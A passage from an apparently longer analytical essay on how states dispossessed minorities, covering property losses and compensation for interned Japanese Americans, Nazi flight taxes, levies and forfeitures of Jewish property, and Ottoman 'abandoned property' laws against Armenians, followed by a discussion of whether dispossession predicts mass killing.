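For decades writers put the property losses at $400 million and cited the Federal Reserve Bank, but the bank could find no basis for the number. Taylor traced it to an April 1944 report by Mike Masaoka of the Japanese American Citizens League, who attributed it to the bank at a congressional hearing ten years later. The number could hardly have come from the bank's files, since only about a third of the Sacramento cases mention any specific figures.

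Leonard Broom and Ruth Riemer made a better estimate in *Removal and Return* (1949) by surveying former internees in Los Angeles. They found a median loss per adult of $1,000 in property and $2,500 in income. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians extrapolated the property figure to about $77 million for everyone removed. It considered this total conservative, partly because the survey valued personal belongings at 1941 prices. The survey also covered only one city and relied on memories that were about five years old.

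The commission then obtained its own study, Arnold, Barth and Langer's *Economic Losses of Ethnic Japanese as a Result of Exclusion and Detention* (1983). *Personal Justice Denied* (1983), the commission's volume of recommendations, gives the results in 1945 dollars as $108 million to $164 million of lost income and $41 million to $206 million of uncompensated property losses. The total was $810 million to $2 billion in 1983 dollars. The top of the property range is five times the bottom, probably because the tax authorities had destroyed most of the owners' returns from 1939 to 1942.

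Campaigners also quoted $6.2 billion from the same study. At 3 percent annual interest above inflation, $2 billion grows to almost exactly that sum over 38 years, so the larger figure probably includes what the money could have earned.

### The 1948 and 1988 Acts

In 1948 Congress passed the Japanese-American Evacuation Claims Act, which covered property damaged or lost as "a reasonable and natural consequence" of the removal. It excluded lost earnings and the detention itself. People filed 26,568 claims for $148 million, and the government paid about $37 million, or 25 cents on the dollar.

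The Act required claimants to prove their losses, but they had left home with only what they could carry, and few had taken their account books. Justice Department lawyers examined even the smallest items. They allowed $3 for a newspaper advertisement for a car, but refused $7.50 for Japanese records that the owner had destroyed for fear of arrest, on the ground that general wartime hysteria had caused that loss. When evidence was missing, the department's policy was to keep the award low.

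The Justice Department decided only 232 claims in the first two years. In 1951 Congress allowed quick settlements for $2,500 or 75 percent of the claim's value, whichever was less. Someone with a good claim for $2,000 could get $1,500 fairly soon, but someone with a good claim for $10,000 had to take $2,500 or keep waiting. About 22,000 claimants had settled by the end of 1955. Claimants could not appeal to a court until 1956.

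In the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, Congress apologized for the detention and, with amendments in 1992, provided $1.6 billion, enough to pay $20,000 to each surviving internee. The flat sum compensated internees for their detention rather than their lost property, so someone who had been a baby in the camps received as much as someone who had lost a hotel. Most of the American-born generation had been too young to own businesses in 1942, and few of their parents were still alive in 1988, so the people who had lost the most property mostly received nothing under the 1988 Act.

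### Earnings after the camps

Lost working years could also lower pay long afterwards. *Long-Run Labor Market Effects of Japanese American Internment During World War II* (Chin, 2004) used the 1970 census to compare Japanese American men from the West Coast with men from Hawaii, where the army carried out no mass removal. It also separated men old enough to work in 1942 from those still at school. Suppose, with invented figures, that the younger West Coast men earned 5 percent more than their Hawaiian counterparts and the older ones 5 percent less. The effect of the interrupted careers would then be a loss of about 10 percentage points.

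Chin found that internment had reduced men's annual earnings by as much as 9 to 13 percent 25 years later. This estimate assumes that pay would otherwise have changed with age in the same way in both places, and that internment did not disrupt the younger men's careers. The second assumption may be wrong. *Japanese American Wages, 1940-1990*, a dissertation, found that internment lowered the wages of adolescent internees until at least 1960. If some of Chin's younger group also lost earnings, the true loss was larger than the estimate.

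Other economists have found that internees earned more on average in the long run, possibly because removal pushed them out of small family businesses and into places and occupations that paid better. The average effect on earnings is still disputed, but higher wages would not have restored lost property.

### What the courts did

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a citizen's conviction for staying in his home area despite an exclusion order. On the same day, it ruled in *Ex parte Endo* that the government had no authority to detain a citizen it conceded was loyal. By then the owners had been away for more than two years. Senior War Department officials had concluded in the spring of 1943 that military needs no longer justified the exclusion, but the administration did not end it until after the November 1944 election.

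Neither case was about property, and it is hard to see how an owner could have won a property case in 1942. The Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes, but a private buyer, not the government, had acquired the hotel through a signed contract.

California tried to confiscate land outright. In February 1942 its attorney general, Earl Warren, began a campaign to revive the escheat suits against land held in children's names. These suits had all four marks of a legal seizure. Justice Frank Murphy later counted 73 such cases against Japanese owners since the state's Alien Land Law took effect, 59 of them filed after Pearl Harbor.

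One of these cases reached the Supreme Court as *Oyama v. California* (1948). Kajiro Oyama had bought eight acres near San Diego for his son Fred, a citizen, and California sued for the land in 1944 while the army was still keeping the family away. State law presumed that an alien ineligible for citizenship who paid for land in someone else's name was evading the ban. The court held that this presumption denied Fred equal protection, since other children could accept land from their parents without having to disprove evasion. California's supreme court struck down the whole law in 1952.

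Constitutional rights thus protected recorded title much better than they protected people or their movable goods. In one county that Taylor cites, 205 Japanese farmers owned their land and only 37 had disposed of it before 1945. The children's citizenship also mattered, as did the distinguished service of Japanese American soldiers, which had improved public opinion by the time Congress and the courts took up the property claims. The emergency had also ended by then, so judges no longer had to overrule a general in wartime.

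### Who gained

The treasury gained almost nothing from the sales. Those who gained were second-hand dealers, neighbours, competing farmers, and landlords who got their land back with a crop on it. At the end of 1942 the secretary of the Western Growers Protective Association reported very satisfactory prices on almost everything its members shipped. Taxpayers paid for the soldiers, as they had on the frontier, and also helped the people and companies taking over Japanese farms. The farm agency had lent them more than $3.4 million by the end of May 1942, and some of the companies had links to growers' and shippers' associations.

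Some of these competitors had pressed for removal. Farm organizations had backed the land laws a generation earlier, and in 1942 an officer of the Salinas growers' association admitted to the *Saturday Evening Post* that the growers wanted the Japanese out "for selfish reasons". Morton Grodzins's *Americans Betrayed* (1949) put much of the blame on such groups. Jacobus tenBroek and two colleagues argued instead in *Prejudice, War and the Constitution* (1954) that hostility was widespread among the public and that the army and the president made the decision. The second view seems closer to the truth because the growers could not have removed anyone by themselves, though they had good reason to want the exclusion to last.

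The army's restraint in Hawaii suggests what might have prevented mass removal on the mainland. About 158,000 people of Japanese descent lived in Hawaii, much closer to Japan, and they made up 37 percent of the population. Chin lists several explanations for the restraint, including a shortage of transport, a different general and the damage that mass removal would have done to the islands' economy. On the mainland, Japanese Americans grew much of the lettuce, but other farmers could take over their fields. Humans who owned a great deal in a digital economy but did almost none of its work would be even easier to replace.

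## Jews in Nazi Germany: special taxes, forced sales and forfeiture

Most of what Japanese Americans lost went to private buyers, whereas the German government wanted the proceeds from Jewish property for itself. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, about 500,000 Jews lived in Germany, less than 1 percent of the population. Over the next decade the state took most of their property, largely through tax offices, currency offices and banks. The state deported and murdered most of those who had not managed to leave.

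### Charges for leaving

Two of the main instruments were older than the Nazi government. In December 1931, after a banking crisis, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning introduced a flight tax to stop wealthy people from moving their money abroad. Emigrants with property worth more than 200,000 marks or a yearly income above 20,000 marks had to pay a quarter of the value of what they owned. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website for history teachers, notes that the tax originally covered only people who left before the end of 1932.

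The Nazis kept the flight tax and in May 1934 lowered the property threshold to 50,000 marks. The tax applied to the whole fortune, so anyone above the threshold owed at least 12,500 marks. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazis Exacted $70,000,000 Flight Tax in 4 Years* (1937) quotes a German newspaper's remark that the tax, once a deterrent, had become "a substantial item of German revenue". One Jewish family paid $6.4 million of the $15 million the tax raised in 1934–35.

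Feldman, Dean and colleagues (2003), in *Confiscation of Jewish Property in Europe, 1933–1945*, describe how officials looked for people who might soon owe the tax. In 1936, customs investigators in Bielefeld asked the tax offices for a list of "non-Aryans" with at least 50,000 marks, and asked the police to withdraw their passports. Anyone on the list who wanted a new passport had to deposit a quarter of their assets. From 1937, the post office, the railway, estate agents and removal firms helped watch for Jews preparing to leave.

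Currency controls, which also dated from 1931, cost emigrants even more. Nobody could move money abroad without permission. Emigrants had to deposit whatever remained after tax in a blocked account at a subsidiary of the central bank, which converted it to foreign currency at a discount. The discount rose from 20 percent in 1934 to 68 percent in June 1935, 81 percent in October 1936, 90 percent in June 1938 and 96 percent in September 1939. In 1939 a Frankfurt woman sold securities for 10,117.50 marks and received $243.50 in her American account, about 6 percent of their value.

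Few of these currency rules mentioned Jews before 1935 (Banken 2006, *The Influence of the SS on the Foreign Exchange Controls*). They affected Jews most because Jews emigrated in much larger numbers than other Germans. Officials tightened the rules whenever they noticed people getting around them. For a while emigrants could take jewellery but not gold, so they bought jewellery at pawnshop auctions. From 1935 the authorities controlled that more strictly. In December 1936 a new clause let currency offices restrict the property of anyone they suspected of planning to emigrate. The offices eventually used it against Jews who had no plans to leave.

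Those who stayed also lost property, often without any special law. The Silberbachs of Cologne had let their shop to a chain of Jewish butchers, which went bankrupt in 1935 after a boycott. Nobody else would rent premises with a "Jewish" reputation, and some of the tenants upstairs had stopped paying. The state had promised tax relief to all landlords in this position, but the city repeatedly refused it to the Silberbachs. The city seized the house for unpaid tax in 1937 and auctioned it for a fraction of its value two days after the family fled to the Netherlands in November 1938. Another Jewish landlord had to pay 86 percent of his rental income in tax. When non-Jews bought such houses, the tax office often gave them the relief at once.

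### From declaration to forfeiture

On 26 April 1938, six weeks after annexing Austria, the government ordered all Jews with more than 5,000 marks to declare what they owned. On 9 and 10 November, in the pogrom known as Kristallnacht, Nazis burned synagogues, wrecked thousands of shops and sent about 30,000 Jewish men to concentration camps. The government then fined the victims 20 percent of the property they had declared under the April order, to be paid in four instalments, with a target of one billion marks. In October 1939 it added a fifth instalment, raising the levy to 25 percent.

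The April forms made this levy very easy to collect. Owners had already listed and valued their assets, under threat of prison and confiscation for false answers. Without the forms, tax offices would have had to find and value each family's assets in the weeks after the pogrom, when the owners had every reason to hide them. A state that already held every land title and bank balance in electronic form could skip the declarations.

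Jews who had already emigrated often declared the property they had left in Germany, hoping to save part of it. Martin Dean, in his essay for Feldman and colleagues, found that the tax office routinely sent these emigrants' levy files to the security police, who used them to decide whose citizenship to revoke. Anyone who lost their citizenship this way also forfeited their property to the state.

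Private buyers had been acquiring Jewish businesses since 1933, in what the Nazis called "Aryanization". Some early buyers paid a fair price. Later, officials checked that prices were low and that buyers paid nothing for goodwill, meaning a firm's reputation and regular customers. After the pogrom, the government made such sales compulsory. It barred Jews from running shops, and a decree of 3 December let officials order an owner to sell a business or land by a deadline. If he did not, they could appoint a trustee to sell it. Officials could also make the buyer pay the state for approving the sale.

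Officials had already tried out the last instrument, forfeiture, on emigrants. A law of July 1933 let the government revoke the citizenship of Germans abroad and confiscate what they had left behind. Until 1936 the government used it mainly against political opponents. There were 155 cases in 1936, more than 4,000 in 1938, and about 10,000 each in 1939 and 1940. The Moabit-West tax office in Berlin handled the property. Its staff notified debtors and creditors, corrected the title deeds and sold the assets.

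The Eleventh Decree to the Reich Citizenship Law, issued on 25 November 1941, automatically stripped every German Jew living abroad of citizenship and property. A secret order eight days later extended it to Jews in the occupied eastern territories, where Germany was then deporting them. The state could now take a family's property by deporting the family across the border. The Moabit-West tax office had needed two or three people to handle confiscated property in the mid-1930s, but its successor employed more than 400 by October 1942.

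### One fortune in 1934 and in 1939

The table uses real rates to show how these charges added up for an invented emigrant with a declared fortune of 100,000 marks in cash and securities. By 1939 wealthier emigrants also had to pay a charge through the Jewish communities to fund the departure of Jews without money. JTA's *New Emigration Tax Nets 20,000,000 Marks for Nazis* gives the average charge as 6 to 8 percent of assessed wealth, and the table uses 7 percent. The table also assumes that the tax office charged the flight tax on what remained after the levy.

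| Marks | Late 1934 | End of 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared fortune | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Levy after the pogrom, 25% | none | 25,000 |
| Flight tax, 25% | 25,000 | 18,750 |
| Charge through the Jewish community | none | 7,000 |
| Paid into the blocked account | 75,000 | 49,250 |
| Lost on exchange | 15,000 | 47,280 |
| Value received abroad | 60,000 | 1,970 |

The 1934 emigrant kept 60 percent of his wealth, while the 1939 emigrant kept about 2 percent, or less than $800 at the official rate. The exchange discount caused most of the drop. Even if the government had abolished all three taxes in 1939, that year's emigrant would have received only 4,000 marks' worth of foreign currency.

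The table also assumes that he sold everything at its full value. Tax offices used standard valuations, so the charges did not necessarily fall when an owner sold cheaply under pressure. If he had received only 60,000 marks for property valued at 100,000, the same charges would have left him 9,250 marks for the blocked account, worth 370 marks abroad.

### What the state gained

Former finance ministry officials reported the revenue from these measures to the Allied occupation authorities in 1947. Ritschl's *Fiscal Destruction* (2019) uses their report to estimate both the revenue and the wealth it came from.

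| Instrument | Million marks |
|---|---|
| Flight tax, April 1933 to March 1938 | 252 |
| Emigrants' other losses on blocked money, same years | 527 |
| Flight tax, April 1938 to March 1945 | 689 |
| Levy after the November 1938 pogrom | 1,127 |
| Confiscations under the decrees of late 1938 | 54 |
| Forfeitures under the decree of November 1941 | 778 |

The last two rows include budgeted figures for 1944, because the actual receipts are unknown.

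Ritschl estimated the owners' wealth from these tax yields. A 25 percent levy that raised 1.127 billion marks implies that Jews in Germany had about 4.5 billion marks of taxable property in 1938. By the same reasoning, those who paid flight tax before then had owned about 1 billion. The total is 5.5 billion, or 6.5 billion with the 1947 report's rough allowance for other losses before 1938. Slightly more than half of this wealth was in land, buildings and equipment. Jews therefore owned between 0.9 and 1.6 percent of Germany's private stock of such assets, while making up 0.77 percent of the population.

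These figures are cautious, since the taxes missed small fortunes and anything that owners had managed to hide. Helen Junz, another economist who studied the 1938 declarations, thought Jewish wealth could have been as high as 16 billion marks in 1933, but even that would be only about 3 percent of private capital. Ritschl's shorter article *Fiscal destruction* (2019) notes that Nazi officials believed Jews owned up to 20 percent of the country's wealth, and they apparently based their plans on that belief. In the comparison of law and force, W should therefore stand for the wealth the taker believes exists, which may be many times the actual amount.

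From 1938 on, the state collected about 2.65 billion marks in taxes and confiscations, or 59 percent of the wealth implied by the levy. Including the cash and buildings left over from the compulsory national association of Jews, the share was between 66 and 70 percent. Ritschl explains the rest inconsistently, suggesting in the body of the paper that buyers who paid far below market value must have taken much of it, but concluding that the owners probably spent it. Both seem likely, since people whom the state had barred from earning a living had to use up their savings, and the decrees of late 1938 raised so little that buyers evidently kept most of their gains.

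Ritschl argues that such modest sums cannot support an economic explanation of the Holocaust, and names Götz Aly's *Hitler's Beneficiaries* (2005) as one such explanation. Aly argues that the regime bought the loyalty of ordinary Germans by keeping their taxes low and sharing out plunder from Jews and from the occupied countries. Ritschl's argument is stronger for German Jews, because the 2.65 billion marks, spread over seven years, equalled about 3 percent of one year's national income. But his figures leave out the far larger Jewish populations of the occupied countries, so they do not settle Aly's wider claim.

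In November 1938 rearmament had also left the treasury very short of cash, and Göring told senior officials that the levy would bring relief. That year's levy payments and flight tax together came to about 840 million marks, roughly 5 percent of the central government's tax revenue. This seems too little to explain the persecution, but enough to explain why the finance ministry cooperated so readily. Göring that month resembled North and Weingast's king, who seizes wealth because he needs money immediately.

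### Who managed to leave

The government wanted Jews to emigrate until it banned them from leaving in October 1941, but it charged them heavily to go. Ritschl thinks the charges kept many of them in Germany. An emigrant who paid the flight tax lost 25 percent of his fortune to it, and the blocked account paid out only a share of the rest. Ritschl puts that share at 10 percent in 1937, which means a total loss of 92.5 percent. With the 81 percent discount that Feldman and colleagues report for most of that year, the loss would be about 86 percent. Jews who stayed faced no comparable national tax until late 1938, when the levy narrowed the difference.

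Emigration rose sharply then. About 130,000 Jews had left by early 1938, and roughly 118,000 more left in 1938–39. But the pogrom came at the same time, and the police released many of the men they had arrested only on condition that they emigrate, so the totals can't show how much the tax change mattered. The flight tax also directly affected only a small minority. In Hamburg only about 15 percent of Jews were rich enough to owe the levy, which started at 5,000 marks, and the flight tax started at 50,000. But the exchange discount affected anyone with savings.

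By the end of 1938 more than two-thirds of Germany's Jewish community was still in the country, and historians have long debated whether people underestimated the danger or had nowhere to go. *The Refugee's Dilemma* (Buggle, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) used a list of Jewish residents that the German Federal Archives had spent more than a decade compiling to study the decision to leave. It assumed that people of similar age born in the same town probably knew each other, and looked at pairs who had since moved to different cities, so that a local riot or a hostile mayor could not have affected both directly.

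People were more likely to emigrate after the police had detained such acquaintances elsewhere, or after the acquaintances had emigrated. An increase of one standard deviation in how many had already left raised a person's yearly chance of leaving by 1.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the average. In the paper's model, if foreign countries had let refugees work after the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which took away Jews' full citizenship, 12 to 20 percent more would have left and 6 to 10 percent fewer would have died. Obstacles to entering other countries held back more people than misjudgement of the danger did.

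The list does not record wealth, so this study cannot test Ritschl's claim about taxes. According to the study, wealth could have either helped or hindered emigration, since the rich could pay for the journey but had more to lose by leaving. For most people, foreign entry rules were probably the bigger obstacle. The charges made entry harder, because many countries asked whether immigrants could support themselves, and Germany was sending people abroad with almost nothing.

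The security police recognized the contradiction. Their chief, Reinhard Heydrich, said after the pogrom that his men in Vienna had made rich emigrants pay for poor ones, because the poor were harder to get rid of. Adolf Eichmann ran the Vienna office that organized this, which opened in August 1938. Far more Jews left the city in the following year than in the first months after the annexation.

### Looters and officials in Vienna

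German Jews had lost their property over several years, but Jews in Vienna began losing theirs within days. When German troops marched into Austria on 12 March 1938, local Nazis and many people who cared little about Nazism broke into Jewish homes and shops and took cash, furs, carpets and furniture. About 25,000 men made themselves "commissars" of Jewish businesses. Botz (2016), in *The Jews of Vienna from the "Anschluß" to the Holocaust*, cites a Nazi estimate that Jews had owned 36,000 of the city's 146,000 businesses. After this first wave, 26,000 of the Jewish businesses were left.

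This was forcible seizure on a large scale, and it alarmed the government in Berlin. Many of the commissars did not know how to run a business and ruined the ones they took. According to *Persecution of Jews*, published by DÖW, a Vienna archive on Austrian resistance and Nazi crimes, the uncontrolled looting cost the Nazi state considerable assets. Josef Bürckel, whom Hitler had put in charge of Austria's absorption into Germany, complained that robbery and theft had tarnished the movement's history. He wanted to remove Jews from the economy by legal means and without seriously damaging trade.

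As a result, a new Property Transaction Office opened on 18 May. It received the compulsory declarations and decided which firms to close, which to transfer, and to whom. According to EHRI's *Vermögensverkehrsstelle Wien*, an entry in a Holocaust research database, the declarations became the basis of later confiscations. Bürckel could not just dismiss the commissars, who were mostly party members, so he first legalized them as a necessary evil. He promised to remove most by August. JTA reported that summer that hundreds had gone, but only after padlocking the shops they had been running.

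The office did not make the seizures milder or end the looting. According to Botz, methods that officials had developed in Vienna in response to the disorder spread to the rest of the Reich. Gedenkdienst, an Austrian organization for Holocaust remembrance, reports that Nazis in Vienna robbed about 5,000 more shops and businesses after the November pogrom, even though Heydrich had opposed arbitrary plunder. The police then took inventories, and only shops that the looters had spared or that the property office planned to transfer were supposed to reopen.

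Göring was furious about the waste. At a meeting on 12 November he told Heydrich he would rather they had killed 200 Jews than destroyed such valuable things. An insurance executive explained that much of the broken plate glass belonged to non-Jewish landlords, and that replacements would have to come from Belgium and be paid for in scarce foreign currency. The government made the Jewish owners repair the damage at their own expense and confiscated their insurance payments. Göring then imposed the levy. He objected to people destroying or pocketing goods that he had meant to take for rearmament, but his remark shows that he had no moral objection to violence.

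Following legal procedure also gave buyers a recorded title, which mattered to companies such as the insurer Allianz for the same reasons it later mattered to Rosneft. In Fraenkel's terms, the prerogative state, which exercised power without legal limits, needed the clerks of the normative state, which administered ordinary law.

Non-Jews could also tell from the law that they were safe. The Nuremberg Laws defined a Jew mainly by the number of Jewish grandparents. Botz argues that the public would not reliably have tolerated radical measures while it was unclear whom they covered. A non-Jewish shopkeeper could look up his grandparents and conclude that the levy did not apply to him. In Russia, by contrast, vague charges leave every owner unsure whether he is safe, but either method can stop owners from acting together. The Nazis were more careful with owners who had protectors abroad. In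 Austria they were cautious with the largest industrial firms and left the property of foreign Jews alone until the war began.

Finally, legal forms persuaded many owners to cooperate, which looters could not have counted on. Robert Goldmann, who escaped to the United States with his parents, remembered that his father had illegally moved some money abroad in the mid-1930s. His mother insisted on bringing it back, less from fear of the currency police than from shame at breaking the law and behaving as Nazi propaganda said Jews did. Susanne Meinl, who retells the story in her essay for Feldman and colleagues, thinks this kind of honesty greatly helped the state to take everything.

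We can't compare the usable share under law and force exactly, because nobody recorded what the looters took. But the state's own figure was 59 to 70 percent, and it collected the wealth with a few hundred extra clerks and the existing tax offices, which suggests that legal procedure served it well. Procedure could also hide a good deal of theft. In January 1934, two men with official identity cards came to the Frankfurt hotel room of Alexander Brinkmann, a salesman who was about to emigrate. They took the 13,000 marks he had just received for his carpets and promised to pay it into his blocked account, but the money never arrived.

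After the war, Allied law in western Germany presumed that Jews who had sold property under the Nazis had done so under duress. Many owners or heirs used the land registers and tax files to recover the property or get a settlement. Brinkmann had no receipt, and after four years of letters the restitution agency told him that the officials had apparently embezzled his money and that it therefore did not have to repay him.

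## Armenians in the Ottoman Empire: deportation followed by property laws

By the time the Ottoman government issued its main property law, in late September 1915, massacres had taken place and most of the Armenians it deported had already left home. German officials, by contrast, took most Jewish property before they deported its owners.

The Committee of Union and Progress (CUP), a Turkish nationalist party, had run the empire as a dictatorship since 1913 and took it into the First World War on Germany's side. About a quarter of the population was Christian, mostly Greek and Armenian. From 1915 to 1917 the government drove most of the Armenians towards the Syrian desert. Estimates of the dead range from 600,000 to 1.5 million, and many historians put the number at about a million.

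### The order of events in 1915

Kaiser's *Financing the Ruling Party and Its Militants in Wartime* uses Ottoman telegrams to reconstruct events in the eastern province of Erzerum, where the authorities began deporting 30,000 Armenians on 15 May. On 24 May Britain, France and Russia announced that they would hold Ottoman officials personally responsible for crimes against humanity. Kaiser thinks this reminded Talaat, the interior minister, that his deportation orders had no basis in Ottoman law. Three days after the announcement, the government passed a temporary law that let commanders deport civilians for military reasons but contained nothing about property.

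On 30 May the cabinet promised the deportees the value of the property they left behind. Secret instructions of 10 June gave the details in 34 articles, but they took weeks to reach every local administration. By 17 June the governor of Erzerum was already reporting that almost all the Armenians had left. Many of them died in the Euphrates gorge near Kemah, where gendarmes and party militiamen robbed the deportees and then shot them, stabbed them or pushed them off the cliffs.

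The instructions set up commissions to deal with "abandoned" property. Each had a chairman, an administrator and a treasury official, and answered to the interior ministry. The commissions were to record each item's value and owner. They were to auction animals, crops and anything perishable, and deposit the money in the owner's name. They were also to settle Muslim refugees from the Balkans and the Caucasus in the emptied villages. According to *Confiscation and Colonization* (Ungor 2011), there were officially 33 commissions, and in towns without one, the local CUP branch often did the work.

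In a notice put up on 15 June, officials in Kayseri told Armenians to list their belongings, promised to return everything when they came back, and threatened to prosecute anyone who bought or sold valuables. Japanese Americans had a few days to sell what they could, but the Ottoman government banned Armenians from selling to foreigners, renting out their houses, sending goods to relatives abroad or leaving valuables with American missionaries. These bans kept the property where the commissions could find it, and they make little sense if the government meant the owners to keep its value.

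### A promise without a procedure

The law of 26 September 1915 had eleven articles. A commission would report on each deported person's property, debts and claims on others, and a court would liquidate the estate based on that report. Creditors in the empire had two months to apply and foreign creditors had four. The treasury would hold any surplus for the owner. The law also cancelled transfers that owners had made in the fifteen days before their deportation. A regulation in November prescribed the layout of the ledgers.

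No rule explained how a deportee could collect the money. In February 1918 a commission from several ministries acknowledged that the owners had still not been paid. In *The Spirit of the Laws*, Akçam and Kurt (2015) argue that people who commit genocide can use a legal system without abolishing it. The official Turkish account is that the state was resettling the Armenians and would compensate them. *The Spirit of the Laws* points out that a government with that plan would have written rules about where the deportees would live and how they would be paid, but this one wrote detailed rules only about disposing of their property. The argument is strong and relies on the government's own documents.

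Even if the treasury had paid the owners, they would have received very little. In August 1915 the interior ministry told the provinces to auction Armenian property for the benefit of the local Turkish population, which in practice meant selling it cheaply. One buyer in Kayseri paid 200 lira for a workshop and sold it two days later for 2,000. Even with no debts deducted, the original owner would have been due only a tenth of the market price.

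The cabinet had issued the law without a vote in parliament. When the Senate discussed it in December, Ahmed Rıza, a founder of the CUP who had broken with its leaders, objected that the owners had not abandoned anything, because the state had forced them out. He said that throwing a man out of his village and then selling his goods "is not lawful at any period of time". He warned that nothing would be left by the time parliament could reject the law. He tried to have it suspended until the end of the war, but failed.

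### Why the takers wanted statutes

The men who ran the deportations had seized almost everything by force, but they had not agreed on who would keep it. *Confiscation and Destruction* (Ungor and Polatel, 2011) describes institutions and individuals competing for the property. The army wanted it for the war. The interior ministry wanted to create a Turkish business class, and in January 1916 Talaat ordered the provinces to set up companies with only Muslim shareholders. Shares were to cost half a lira or one lira, so that tradesmen and farmers could afford them. Refugees also needed homes, and Talaat's notebook lists 20,545 buildings that they received in 1915. Other ministries took buildings for offices, and party leaders took some of the best houses for themselves.

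The government also had to stop its own agents from keeping the goods. At Kemah, the killers took cash, watches and jewellery, and even accepted cheques from wealthy prisoners. In August 1915 military investigators began looking into what had happened to the goods. Kaiser found that they treated theft from Armenians as theft from the state and left the murders out of the inquiry. They confronted Mirza Bey, a militia leader who had boasted of killing 70,000 Armenians, about 7,000 missing gold pounds and a Muslim shepherd whom his men had hit with a stray bullet. Another suspect, Seydi Bey, had posted a parcel of valuables to Constantinople for his mother, addressed to his uncle, the same Senator Rıza. This doesn't show that the senator knew what was in it.

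The inquiry had little effect on important people. The interior ministry promoted the district governor, who was said to have shared in the loot, and refused to send back the local party secretary for questioning. Ungor reports that elsewhere, too, the ministry took property back from ordinary embezzlers, but those with friends in the party usually kept it. The law probably increased the government's usable share somewhat, mainly at the expense of people without connections.

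Complaints from foreign creditors were another reason for legislation. German and Austrian firms had lent money to Armenian merchants and complained that the commissions had no legal authority to sell the merchants' assets. *Laws and Decrees*, an account based on Ungor and Polatel's book, traces the September law partly to this pressure. The German embassy protested in July and again on 13 September, and the law appeared two weeks later. The law did not satisfy the creditors, and German legal scholars and businessmen in the capital called it the "legalization of pillage".

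Anyone who moved into an Armenian house needed a title that would remain valid after a change of government. In *The Confiscation of Armenian Properties*, an interview by Ketsemanian (2013), Ümit Kurt adds a political motive. He says the CUP knew that property would give local people a stake in the deportations, and that in many towns provincial notables with party connections got most of the property.

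### Return and recovery under the Republic

After the Ottoman defeat in 1918, a new government in Istanbul let deportees go home, and in January 1920 it ordered the return of their property. By then a rival nationalist government controlled most of Anatolia. It annulled the order in September 1922 and revived the 1915 law, with changes, in April 1923. The Republic of Turkey, founded that October, built on these rules.

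The rules were odd because the state never quite claimed to own the property. In a secret session in November 1922, a deputy argued that the owners had fled and that everything now belonged to the state. The finance minister corrected him, saying that it was abandoned property and that the treasury had to keep the income in accounts for the people who had disappeared.

Several measures together meant that almost none of the Armenian owners could collect the proceeds of their property. Under the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, as Turkey applied it, owners could recover property only if they were present with it on 6 August 1924. The government refused to let Armenian refugees return as a group, and it rejected powers of attorney from those abroad. A 1925 law set the value of the property at its 1915 level, although prices had since risen more than tenfold. In 1927 the government gave itself the power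 to strip nationality from people who had stayed abroad since July 1923 and had not taken part in the War of Independence. In 1928 the state gave title deeds to other refugees living in Armenian houses. It also moved the balances in the owners' accounts into its own budget, although the law promising them their proceeds was still in force.

Parliament did not repeal the abandoned property laws until 1986. In 2001 the land registry told its offices not to give anyone deeds or information about such property. *The Spirit of the Laws* argues that the owners' rights still exist, because no government ever openly denied them. This argument may help in a future lawsuit, but an heir who cannot see the register would have trouble bringing one.

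Greek owners fared somewhat better than Armenians during the war. The government generally did not liquidate their property, partly because it hoped to exchange it for the property of Muslims leaving Greece, whereas the Armenians had no state that could offer such an exchange.

### Does dispossession lead to killing?

Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) gives the best-known sequence. Officials first defined who was a Jew, then expropriated Jews, concentrated them in ghettos and annihilated them. Hilberg saw this as an administrative process in which each step prepared the next. He wrote that the fate of Europe's Jews was sealed when a civil servant first put a definition of "non-Aryan" into an ordinance in 1933. That seems too strong, since Nazi policy for years afterwards was to make Jews emigrate. The sequence also describes Germany better than the occupied Soviet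 Union, where German units shot hundreds of thousands of Jews in 1941 without the earlier steps.

The Armenian case fits Hilberg's sequence badly. In October 1915, months after the massacres began, the interior ministry was still telling officials in Aleppo that Protestant and Catholic Armenians counted as Armenians. But Armenians had been losing land for decades. Between 1890 and 1910 their Patriarchate in Constantinople recorded about 7,000 cases, and a commission that reviewed them found no trial that had ended in a conviction. If Hilberg's second stage, expropriation, includes unpunished land theft as well as decrees, the Ottoman Empire went through it before 1915.

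Statistical work offers surprisingly little help. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) is the best-known study. It compares 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. Harff measured possible risk factors a year before the killing began. Six of them together sorted the cases correctly 74 percent of the time:

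- the scale of the upheaval
- earlier genocides
- an exclusionary ideology
- autocracy
- rule by an ethnic minority
- low trade with other countries

Seizure of property is not on the list. The design also leaves out governments that dispossess a minority in peacetime.

Nobody seems to have counted how often dispossession was not followed by killing, a gap that matters because historians usually start from the genocides. In an invented example, 50 governments strip a minority of its property by law and 5 of them go on to kill it, while 5 other governments kill a minority without such laws. Half of the 10 mass killings then followed dispossession, but nine in ten dispossessions did not end in killing. Dispossession could still be a useful warning. If there were also 1,000 minorities that kept their property, and the other 5 killings were among them, a dispossessed minority would be 20 times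 as likely to be killed as one that kept its property.

Several groups have been dispossessed without mass killing, including Japanese Americans and Japanese Canadians. In 1942 Turkey imposed a wealth tax at far higher rates on non-Muslims than on Muslims, auctioned the property of those who could not pay, and sent about 1,400 men to labour camps, where 21 died. It cancelled the tax in 1944. Iraq froze the assets of departing Jews in 1951, and about 120,000 left for Israel. Uganda's Idi Amin expelled the country's Asians in 1972 and handed out their shops. His government did not massacre them, although it killed a great many other Ugandans. These cases are too few and too conveniently chosen to show how often dispossession leads to mass killing, but they show that it does not always do so.

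Dispossession could lead to killing in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. Losing property can take away the means to flee or resist, and Ungor concludes that each loss left the Armenians more defenceless. At the Kemah bridge, guards let deportees cross if they could pay and killed many who could not. Money therefore sometimes bought survival, at least for a while, but it also attracted robbers. In Iraq and Uganda, the owners lost nearly everything but had somewhere to go, which probably mattered more than what they could carry.

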